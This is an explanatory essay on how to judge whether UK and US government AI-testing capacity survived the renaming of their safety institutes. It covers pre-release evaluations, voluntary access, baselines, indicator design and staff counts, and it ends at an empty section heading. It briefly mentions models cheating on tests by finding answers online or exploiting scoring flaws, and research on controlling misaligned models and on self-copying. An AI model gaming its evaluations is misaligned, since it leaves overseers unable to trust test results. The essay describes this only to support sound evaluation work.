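# How to judge whether government AI safety capacity survived the renaming of the US and UK institutes

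## The two institutes and their changes of name

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before their release. Both began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The US Commerce Department dropped "Safety" in June 2025, when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had become CAISSI by October 2026. Here, "UK institute" and "US centre" refer to the two bodies under any of these names.

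The two governments thus removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. That does not establish whether they also gave up the ability to examine a new model independently of its developer, and judging that requires some idea of what such an examination involves.

### Testing a model before its release

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. The developer lets the institute's staff use a finished or nearly finished model under a voluntary access agreement, which also covers matters such as confidentiality. Sometimes the developer supplies a second version with some of the safeguards removed. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from being misused or from acting harmfully, such as training it to refuse questions about making a weapon. The second version is important because if a model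 with its safeguards on gives no help with a dangerous task, the testers may have learned only that it refuses, and a determined user can often get around a refusal.

The staff then ask the model expert-level questions in biology or chemistry. They give it control of a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets. They also try to get past its safeguards with prompts. They may also measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the US centre, is taking public comments on a draft guide to such studies until 22 February 2027.

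Interpreting the results also takes skill. A model can pass a test by cheating, for instance by finding the answer online or exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research article on this problem. Evaluators also need statistics to judge how well a score generalises. A model that solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks has a 60% success rate on those tasks, but its rate on hacking tasks in general is less certain. Another NIST document argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis.

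Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to change something, and briefs its own government. The developer decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. The public may get a full report from the institute, a paragraph in the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards), or nothing. In an early example that was made public, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024, covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

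### Nobody has to take part

Neither body can make a developer hand over a model. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government said in the institute's founding paper of November 2023 that it was not a regulator. On their website, AI Security Institute staff describe a collaboration in which companies give them access to models before release and they "support" the companies' decisions on safety.

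The US position is much the same. The centre's official task list refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was blunter at an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports him saying that people want somewhere to go to ask whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it". Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 did not change this. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order only encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

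The US centre also had no law establishing it. In late June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office was created by announcement, and until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reshape it the same way, as happened with the renamings.

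A developer that is in a hurry or expects an awkward result can therefore shorten or skip a test, and the institute can only complain. But a government can test a model without asking if the company has published its weights, the files needed to run it. The US centre did this in 2026 with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Such tests take skill, but they are not evidence that American developers still give the centre access to their models.

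### The UK: from Safety to Security

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in spring 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" was the usual word for the most capable models of the day). At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its stated mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its functions were to evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research, and pass information between government, companies, researchers and other countries. The evaluations were to cover abilities that help with weapons or hacking, the effects of AI on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control.

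Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name on 14 February 2025, around the time of the Munich Security Conference. The government said that "Security" better described a body concerned with serious risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It added a team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which seems slightly inconsistent with adding one subject and dropping another.

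The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This is calmer in tone than the 2023 version but similar in substance. The two versions compare task by task as follows.

- **Kept:** testing models before and after release; research on making them safer; informing the British government and its allies. Loss of control is still there as well, under the headings of control (keeping hold of a system that is somewhat misaligned) and autonomy (whether a model could copy itself or do AI research unaided).
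- **Dropped:** bias, which the founding paper had included among the effects on society.
- **Added:** criminal misuse, as a subject with its own team.

The UK institute dropped bias but still lists AI's effects on society among its research topics. These include the use of AI to influence people's views and the resilience of critical sectors as they adopt it. The published programme therefore covers more than hacking and weapons, despite the word "Security" in the institute's name.

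### The US: from Safety to Standards

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. A wiki article, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, dates the institute's first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. Two months later, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI made the institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing.

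After the change of president, the institute's future was in doubt for some months. In May 2025, two people familiar with the plans told Axios that the administration was about to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including its international work. The draft suggests that officials had decided to continue most of the work before they settled on a name, and that they were considering a name with "Safety" in it until shortly before the final choice.

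Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. He justified the change by saying that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security for too long, and that the new centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. A week later, NIST's acting director told the agency's advisory committee that the centre would stay inside NIST (slides in Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science and innovation policy, reprinted the Commerce Department's list of six tasks for the centre. The table compares these with the tasks the department and the Biden memorandum gave the institute in 2023 and 2024.

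| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Primary government contact for voluntary testing | Primary government contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | For security; help with voluntary industry standards | Kept, with "safety" gone |
| Tests of developers' models | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, harmful autonomous behaviour | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept, with autonomy no longer on the list |
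| Marking AI-made content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess their abilities and spread; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards | New purpose |

The opening phrase of the 2025 mission, about industry's primary point of contact, therefore came from the previous administration. Testing models for dangerous abilities was also carried over. The main new element was rivalry with other countries, which appears in three of the six tasks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the announcement as the continuation of the core mission under a new name. Its president added that the centre still needed enough resources and authority to carry out the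 mission, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

A list of tasks is an imperfect guide to work. The 2025 list does not mention developing test methods with foreign institutes, yet NIST's news pages include a joint exercise by the UK institute and the US centre, under the names both took in 2025, and a set of testing practices from the international network of such bodies. That network has also replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

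### The US again: from AI to Super Intelligence

The third renaming is harder to date because the centre's page gives neither a date nor a reason for it. The centre was still called CAISI on 21 July 2026, when Bennet (2026) reported its director's departure in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was edited the next day. By 2 October NIST had also posted a notice that it was updating its communications to use the new term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The centre's new name appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials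 to move to White House* (2026), published on 12 October. The centre was therefore renamed between late July and mid-October, very probably in the two weeks after the order.

If so, the official reason is the order's general one. The White House said that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted at length in Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The passage doesn't concern testing. Still, someone took some care over the centre's name. Swapping one term for the other would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the actual name puts innovation ahead of standards and keeps the old acronym nearly intact.

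The order defines "super intelligence" by borrowing the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The term therefore still covers today's models, though a newcomer could easily misread the centre's name because "superintelligence" ordinarily means a system that outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the change is one of language and leaves statutes, existing regulations and contracts as they were. That may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition.

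On paper, this renaming neither added nor removed any of the centre's tasks. The current NIST page lists the same six as in June 2025, in the same order and almost the same words. The only changes are that "SI" replaces "AI", and "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a partner in the work on standards.

An institute's name and official announcements are a weak guide to whether its work continues. In November 2026, some weeks after the US centre changed its name but not its tasks, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The British announcement of 2025, by contrast, changed the stated subjects of the institute's work but kept the testing of new models.

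## What would count as survival, and against which date

A government can change an institute's name and its work independently of each other. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how this happens by distinguishing an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes and stated goals, from what its staff do from day to day. Organisations whose results are hard for outsiders to judge, such as schools, research units and government bureaucracies, win money and trust largely by having the structure that people expect. Names are part of that structure, and Meyer and Rowan wrote that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services."

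The argument allows two explanations for a renamed institute. Officials may pick a label that new ministers like in order to protect the same old testing. Or a government may keep a testing institute because people expect a modern state to have one, and care little whether it tests anything. Meyer and Rowan called the gap between structure and work "decoupling". They thought organisations with such a gap tend to avoid inspection and keep performance data out of sight, as when hospitals try to ignore their cure rates. They also thought committed staff often keep the real work going informally, so a strange organisation chart does not prove that the work has stopped. This is theory, with hypotheses for others to test, so it is a good reason to check what work an institute does but not evidence of what that check would find.

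The capacity that has to survive is the ability to find out, independently of the developer, what a new model can do and how it can fail, and to get the findings to people who can act on them. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if it is no longer a legal person but its former staff do the same work under a new one. Scholars who follow the work find more continuity than those who follow the legal form. The legal test is little use here because neither body is a separate legal person. The UK institute is part of a government department, and the US centre is part of NIST.

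### Inputs, outputs and effects

The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to evaluating policies, describes a programme as a chain from inputs to outputs, outcomes and long-term impact. A testing institute's inputs are its staff, money, computing power and access to models. Its outputs are evaluations. Outcomes and impact can be grouped as "effects", meaning the decisions that somebody changed because of an evaluation, such as a developer delaying a release or fixing a safeguard.

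Inputs such as staff are more reliable evidence that an institute lacks a capacity than that it has one. An institute needs biologists to run a serious test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but employing ten of them doesn't show that it runs such tests, because they may be writing standards documents instead.

A detailed evaluation is good evidence that somebody had the skill, the computing power and the model at the same time at least once, but the people who ran the test may have left by the time the report appears. A lack of published evaluations is harder to interpret, because the institute may be unable to test, or it may test and tell only the developer and ministers. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) draws a similar distinction between ability and choice for taxes, a common measure of what a state is able to do. The US government showed in the two world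 wars that it could raise far more than it does in peacetime, so its peacetime taxes reflect a choice about the size of government.

An institute exists for its effects, but they are a poor measure of its capacity. Fukuyama rejected measures of final results (which he called outputs) because so much besides government shapes them. He cited the Coleman Report of the 1960s, which showed that American pupils' results depended much more on factors like friends and family than on what the public sector put into education. A model's release date likewise depends on the developer's rivals, lawyers and own tests. *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality* (Holt and Manning, 2014) names two scholars who disagree with him, Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who would judge governments by what they achieve. Their view has some merit, since an institute that nobody heeds is not much use.

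A sensible compromise is to count effects in an institute's favour but not against it. If a developer fixed a safeguard because of an institute's finding, the institute evidently had the capacity to find the flaw, whereas a lack of changes may only mean that the model was fine.

Fukuyama proposed measuring capacity and autonomy. He defined capacity more narrowly than the definition above, as resources plus the professional quality of the staff. Autonomy is officials' freedom to decide how to carry out a task set by politicians, and it shrinks as politicians' orders become more numerous and detailed. He thought performance rises with autonomy at first, because officials bound by detailed rules cannot use their judgement, but eventually falls, because officials who answer to nobody may start setting their own goals. He also thought that more skilled staff should have more freedom.

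Fukuyama considered either measure inadequate without the other. A centre could keep all its testers and still lose the ability to find things out if political appointees chose which models to test, which tests to run and which results to pass on. He also wanted each agency measured separately, because a national average would hide excellent agencies such as those in Brazil. A general decline in American science agencies would therefore not prove that the US centre had declined too.

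Several critics complained that Fukuyama concentrated on governments and ignored private actors, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013). That gap in his scheme matters for AI testing because private companies hold most of the models. If they shut out an institute, it can test only models whose weights anyone can download, even if it is skilled and independent. Access therefore needs its own indicator.

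### Three baselines

A staff count means little without another count to compare it with, and the choice of baseline can decide whether capacity appears to have survived. Three baselines are reasonable.

The end of 2024 is the natural baseline for judging whether capacity survived. Both institutes still had "Safety" in their names and had recently tested a model together, and the new US president had not yet taken office. A comparison with that date includes every later loss, whatever its cause.

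The day before the renaming is the better baseline for judging what the renaming did. In Britain that was 13 February 2025, six weeks after the end of 2024, so the two baselines should give nearly the same answer. In the US it was 2 June 2025, five months after the end of 2024 and after a change of president. Measuring from the end of 2024 includes anything the institute lost in those months, while measuring from 2 June leaves it out. The second American renaming is so recent that there are only weeks of later evidence to compare.

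The remaining baseline is the work that needs doing now. An institute can grow and still fall behind, as these invented figures show.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 30 | 45 |
| Person-months available for testing (10 per person a year) | 300 | 450 |
| New models that need a test | 10 | 25 |
| Person-months per test | 20 | 36 |
| Person-months needed | 200 | 900 |
| Available time as a share of need | 150% | 50% |

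The last row comes from a simple formula:

coverage = (staff × months per person) ÷ (models × person-months per test)

The institute easily passes if its staffing is compared with the end of 2024, because staff numbers have risen by half. But there are 2.5 times as many models and each test takes 1.8 times as much work, so the total testing work is 4.5 times what it was. The institute could test all ten models in 2024 with a third of its time left over, but in 2026 it can test only 12 of the 25.

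This baseline is the most relevant to public safety but also the easiest to skew, because somebody has to decide which models need a test. The same institute can cover them all if only the 12 most capable models need one, or if automation halves the work per test to 18 person-months. Anyone who says an institute is too small for its task should therefore state how many models they have in mind and how much work they think each test takes. If an institute falls behind as the number of models grows, that doesn't show whether the renaming affected it, because it would have faced the same growth under its old name.

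A full year's total is a safer baseline for publications than a single busy quarter. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper on how to tell whether government programmes work, warned that an unstable series tends to drift back towards its trend after an extreme value. If an institute published unusually often in late 2024, its next year would look like a decline even if nothing had gone wrong.

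Six indicators, three baselines and two institutes give 36 possible comparisons, and a writer could support almost any conclusion by choosing among them. The usual protection is to fix the plan before looking at the data. The UK government recommends this for its own evaluations, and asks evaluators who later depart from the plan to explain why. The plan here is to use the end of 2024 to judge survival, the day before the renaming to judge its effect, and the present workload to judge whether the remaining capacity is enough.

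### Did the renaming do it?

A loss that came before the renaming, or that followed a general budget cut, is not evidence against the renaming. But staff may leave because they expect a change, and Axios reported the American plan in May 2025, before the announcement. A resignation in late May could therefore be an effect of the renaming, though showing that would take evidence about the person's reasons, because the date alone suggests otherwise.

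When cuts are general, evaluators can compare the renamed institute with a body that faced the same cuts but kept its name. Suppose the institute falls from 60 technical staff to 45 in a year, a loss of 25%, while the agency's other laboratories lose 20%. At their rate, the institute would have lost 12 people anyway, so three of the 15 departures would be attributed to the renaming. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the renaming the institute would have lost staff at the same rate as the other laboratories, which is doubtful if ministers took a special interest in it.

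Isolating the effect of renaming properly would require a few dozen similar institutes, some renamed at different times and some not, with monthly figures for years before and after. Campbell considered a time series with a comparison group the strongest design short of a true experiment, and he described a study by Baldus that came close to this ideal. Baldus examined US state laws that required the government to reclaim old-age assistance from recipients' estates. He compared each of about 40 cases of states adopting such a law, and another 40 of states dropping one, with similar nearby states that had not changed their laws.

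Both institutes changed their names, so neither can serve as an unrenamed comparison for the other. The British renaming also came with a new list of subjects, and the American one with a new administration and a new set of tasks. The institutes were only 15 and 19 months old when they were renamed, which is too short a time to establish a trend. Statisticians sometimes build an artificial comparison by combining several other cases, which here would be other countries' institutes. This works only if those institutes had followed a similar trend to the renamed one before the change, and there are few of them, all young.

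Campbell noted two further difficulties that apply here. New administrations tend to change how agencies keep records, so figures from before and after may not measure the same thing. This kind of analysis also usually misses gradual changes. Britain's 1967 Breathalyser crackdown began abruptly, and its effect is clear on a chart. An institute can also be renamed in a day, but resignations and shifts in priorities take months, which makes their effects harder to separate from those of other events.

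When no control group exists, the UK government suggests methods such as process tracing. The evaluator sets out the steps by which the renaming would have led to the loss, then looks for evidence of each step and for rival explanations. Strong evidence would include an order to stop a line of tests because it no longer fitted the new name, or a series of candidates turning down job offers because of the new name. Such findings can show that the renaming contributed to a loss, but not how much of the loss it caused.

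Even good records may not show that the renaming caused any cuts, because the politicians who changed the name might have cut the same work under the old one. It is therefore much easier to establish whether capacity survived than whether the new name harmed it. A reader who mainly wants to know if anyone still tests the models only needs to know whether capacity survived.

### Weakest link or average

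Once each indicator has a score, someone has to combine them. The strict rule takes the lowest score as the score of the whole. The averaging rule adds the scores up and divides. Here is an invented institute on which they disagree, with each indicator as a percentage of its level at the end of 2024 and a pass mark of 75:

| Indicator | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | 130 |
| Money and computing power | 140 |
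| Access to new models | 20 |
| Published evaluations | 90 |
| Control of the work | 80 |
| Influence on releases | 80 |

The average is 90, a comfortable pass. The weakest link is 20, a clear failure. (Staff and money are easy to count. A score for control or influence could only be a rough judgement.)

The strict rule seems closer to how testing works, because staff cannot test a model they have no access to, however many of them there are. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives an example of what an average can hide. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures, and another scores 6 on all four. They have the same average, although their conditions are very different. A geometric mean, which here multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 2.14 and 6. It penalizes low scores without letting them alone decide the result. The invented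 institute's geometric mean is 77, a bare pass, which seems generous for a body that has lost four-fifths of its access.

One reason to average the indicators is to limit the effect of errors. Suppose nothing has changed at an institute, but each of six indicators has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly showing a failure. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The strict rule would therefore wrongly fail the institute nearly half the time, whereas in an average a single error counts for only a sixth. Averaging also allows for strengths that make up for weaknesses. More computing power and better software can replace some staff time, and testing openly published models maintains skills while access to other models is poor.

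Averages have their own bias, however. Budgets mostly pay for people, so an index that scores staff and money separately counts much the same thing twice. The OECD warns about such double counting and adds that weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, which applies to equal weights too.

The strict rule works best when it covers only what a test requires: skilled staff, enough computing power, access to the model, and a way for the results to reach someone who can act. Published evaluations and influence on releases don't belong on that list because they are signs that the process worked, and a private report to a minister can be as useful as a public one. Averaging several imperfect measures makes sense within a single requirement, such as staff. If the two rules still disagree about an institute, it is most honest to report both results and name the requirement that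 causes the disagreement.

### Which evidence to trust

Any of these indicators becomes less reliable once someone's budget depends on it. According to Campbell's law, the more decision-makers rely on a number, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. Some American police departments, judged by the share of crimes they solved, recorded complaints only after solving the cases. Burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. Soviet nail factories made big nails when their target was weight and small nails when it was quantity.

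Staff at an AI institute could game its indicators in the same way. If ministers counted the models it tested, staff could run a quick, easy test on every model and skip the thorough ones. If legislators counted technical staff, managers could give policy officers technical job titles. Using several indicators at once makes this harder, though Campbell acknowledged that not everyone thought it would solve the problem. He put some hope in outside evaluators. In Texarkana, where contractors were paid for raising pupils' test scores, an outside evaluator discovered that they had been teaching the answers.

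So the main question to ask of any piece of evidence is whether anyone independent has checked it. On that basis, a reasonable order from most to least trustworthy is:

1. Audited accounts. Someone outside the institute has examined the figures, though they come late and may not separate a small unit from its parent agency.
2. Full evaluation reports with methods and scores. They are stronger still if the developer's system card describes the same test, because the two parties have different interests.
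3. Testimony and written answers to a legislature, where a false statement can have consequences.
4. The institute's own web pages, press releases and job advertisements. These are better for learning what it intends to do than how much it does.
5. Named individuals who speak to reporters, including former staff, who know the place well but may have a grievance or a reputation to protect.
6. Anonymous sources, with several who have direct knowledge ahead of a single one.

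The order reflects reliability, but the most reliable evidence often doesn't cover the point in question. Auditors don't record that a developer handed over a model too late for a proper test, but someone who was there might tell a reporter, and may be right. Axios's two unnamed sources on the American plan were right that most of the tasks would stay but wrong about the new name.

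## Counting technical staff and tracking who leads them

An institute can't test anything without people who know how. The staff count, which looks like the easiest of the six indicators to check, can vary a great deal without any misreporting, depending on whether it includes lawyers, borrowed staff and unfilled posts. A total also doesn't show how experienced the staff are or how long they stay.

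### Who counts

Technical staff are the people who design, run or interpret tests and research. This includes roles that NIST listed in a call for experts to join the US centre: software engineers, AI researchers, hacking and biosecurity specialists, computational and structural biologists, and people who know how to measure what an AI system can do. Policy advisers, lawyers and press officers should not be counted as technical staff.

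Some jobs are harder to classify. The US centre writes voluntary guidelines as well as testing models. Working out how to score a test of AI agents is technical work, but arguing for American interests on a standards committee mostly is not. Managers can count for the share of their time they spend on tests, so a team leader who designs tests two days a week counts as 0.4 of a full-time equivalent.

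The count should include borrowed staff, because they work on tests, but in a separate column, because their employers can recall them. American agencies can take on university researchers for a fixed period under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and they can borrow officials whom another agency keeps paying. The think tank IFP suggests both as stopgaps for the US centre. Contractors belong in the same column if they work on tests under the institute's direction, but not if they only supply it with a finished set of test questions.

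*NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) says that NIST offers experts three ways to work with the centre, which are federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. A guest who runs tests at the centre three days a week would count as 0.6 in the borrowed column, but the staff of a collaborating non-profit would not count.

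Experts elsewhere in government complicate the count. In March 2026 slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described a taskforce on AI and national security that the US centre chairs. The taskforce's members include the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Their scientists don't belong in the centre's headcount. But if the centre can call on another department's chemists, it can do more than its own staff could alone, for as long as that department is willing to help.

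A count of technical staff should never include vacancies, which are ambiguous even as a sign of growth. Ten advertised posts may mean that an institute is expanding, or that ten people have just left. Job titles can also make technical staff hard to find. One NIST vacancy notice called a post "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)", so a search of federal personnel records for scientists could miss the person hired. The notice also warned that the centre's form for expressing interest was not a job application, so the number of people who fill it in is some indication of the centre's appeal but not of its strength.

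Neither government publishes a proper count of its staff. Such a count would list employees and borrowed staff separately, on the same date each year, and give the number who joined and left between counts.

### When the total hides a loss

Judging capacity requires the figures for joiners and leavers because a steady total can hide a large loss of experience. Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff, 45 of whom have enough experience to lead a test of a new model. In one year, 15 of the 45 leave, and the institute replaces them with 15 recruits who have never tested a model.

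To compare the two years, we can count an experienced person's work as 1, a less experienced colleague's as 0.6 and a first-year recruit's as 0.3. These weights are guesses. We also assume that each test needs three experienced people to lead it.

| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 45 | 30 |
| Less experienced staff | 55 | 55 |
| First-year recruits | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
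| Work the staff can do, in experienced full-time equivalents | 78 | 67.5 |
| Tests that can run at the same time | 15 | 10 |

Headcount is unchanged, but the staff can do 13% less work. They can also run a third fewer tests at once, because the number of tests was limited by the number of people who could lead them. Overall turnover, measured as leavers divided by average staff, is 15%, which would not alarm many managers, but turnover among experienced staff, whose number averaged 37.5 over the year, is 40%.

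The damage is not permanent. If ten of the less experienced staff learn enough during the year to lead a test, the institute has 40 leaders and can run 13 tests at once. Some turnover is useful because methods change every few months, and people who arrive from AI companies know how developers currently build and test their models. The harm is greatest when many experienced people leave together before training replacements.

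Seniority also matters because a developer's engineers know their model far better than an outside tester does, and they can usually think of a reason why an awkward result is a mistake in the test. A tester who has examined a dozen models is better placed to judge whether the engineers are right.

### The UK: from about 30 to "over 100"

The UK institute had about 30 technical researchers in 2024. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff". The AI Security Institute gives the figure as "100+" on its website and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the figure evidently excludes them. It is less clear whether the figure includes secondees or counts each part-timer as one person.

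This number comes from the permanent secretary's opening statement on performance. Auditors check such statements for consistency with the accounts but do not certify each figure in them, so the number is weaker evidence than an audited figure, which is normally the best kind. It deserves about as much trust as an answer to Parliament, because the department would be embarrassed to get it wrong, but nobody outside the department has necessarily counted.

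Even so, it is enough for a comparison with 2024. The number of technical staff has more than tripled from about 30, and a fairly large error in either figure would not change the conclusion that it has grown. If the institute already had 60 technical staff by the end of 2024, the number would still have risen by two-thirds since.

The figure "over 100" is much less useful for tracking changes after the institute passed that number. An institute could grow to 160 people, lose 50 of them and still accurately report "over 100" every year. If the number fell to 100 or below, the department could drop the phrase without explanation, so it is worth checking whether the figure still appears. An exact count on 31 March each year would solve the problem, and a member of Parliament could ask for one in a written question.

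The way the institute recruits makes it more important to count leavers. British civil servants normally have to win their posts in open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, has recorded a special recruitment route for the institute. Appointments outside the normal competition are quicker but usually time-limited. Specialists who arrived together may therefore leave together, and a minimum headcount of 100 would not reveal it.

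By the middle of 2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, left both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer in its announcement.

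That is a real loss, because Leung helped build the institute's technical research, and a vice-chair with two other positions can't run it day to day. But Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, were still in charge of the science when the institute listed its leaders in mid-2026. Both had worked there since 2024, and between them they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Ian Hogarth, who led the original taskforce in 2023, was still the institute's chair.

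### The US: estimating an unpublished number

The US centre publishes no headcount. NIST's March 2026 slides covered the centre's tests, partners and guidelines in some detail, but not how many people did the work. They ended with a question for the committee about how NIST could speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers", which suggests that hiring was slower than managers wanted.

Outsiders have only partial evidence of the centre's size. NIST says on its careers page for the centre that "Teams at CAISSI are small", and ABC News called the whole centre "tiny" in November 2026. Neither gives a headcount, but both descriptions make it unlikely that the centre has anything like the UK's 100.

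IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so the centre's funding of about $15 million would pay for roughly 43 at most. The March slides list six subjects the centre was working on: hacking, biology, chemistry, general abilities such as mathematics, the security of AI agents, and test methods. Each subject needs at least about two specialists if they are to check each other's work, which gives a rough minimum of 12. So the centre probably had between 12 and 40 technical employees in 2026, more likely near the middle of that range than at either end. Borrowed staff could add several more.

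Staff pages on NIST's website could narrow the range. *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), for example, lists a research scientist on the centre's Applied Systems team. NIST created the page in June 2026, a year after the first renaming. The "Fed" label marks a federal employee, which helps separate staff from guests. A single page proves very little, since it may appear months after the person starts work or stay up after they leave.

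Ecologists have a method for estimating animal populations from incomplete lists, and it works for staff as well. Suppose 12 people have staff pages, 15 names appear as authors on the centre's reports, and 8 people are on both lists. Then staff pages cover 8 of the 15 authors, or 53%. If they cover the same share of everyone, the total is

12 × 15 ÷ 8 = 22.5

or about 22 people. The method assumes that having a staff page makes a person no more likely to be an author. In practice prominent researchers tend to have both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. People on classified work may appear on neither list. The method also needs recent reports, and the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

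Some evidence suggests the centre was trying to grow. NIST issued its call for experts in December 2025, six months after the renaming, and Smith reported that the centre was expanding to carry out 17 tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan. But federal rules make such experts hard to hire. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, had a maximum salary of $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP thinks the centre needs to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than that to compete with AI companies. NIST can do so through special senior scientific posts or the "excepted service", which lets agencies hire outside the standard process.

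Applicants must be US citizens, which excludes the many AI researchers in America who are not, and they must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. NIST also said in its vacancy notice for a research scientist that it would read only the first two pages of a résumé, which leaves little room for an academic's list of publications.

### What happened to US staff in early 2025

The largest reported threat to the centre's staff came before it changed its name. On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits, and the government can dismiss them more easily than other staff. The institute was 15 months old, so a large share of its staff were probably on probation. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute was "gutted".

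The sources described dismissals they expected, and the story gave no count of people who had already left. A machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, which is a weak source, lists 73 layoffs across NIST but doesn't show how many of those people worked at the institute. It also dates the departure of Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, to February 2025.

Kelly's exit and any dismissals in the next few weeks count as losses since the end of 2024, but without evidence of people's reasons, they can't be counted as effects of the renaming in June. The size of the loss is unknown because there is no headcount for 2024 either. The range of 12 to 40 is too wide to show whether a centre shrank from 35 technical staff to 20 or grew from 20 to 35.

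### The US directors

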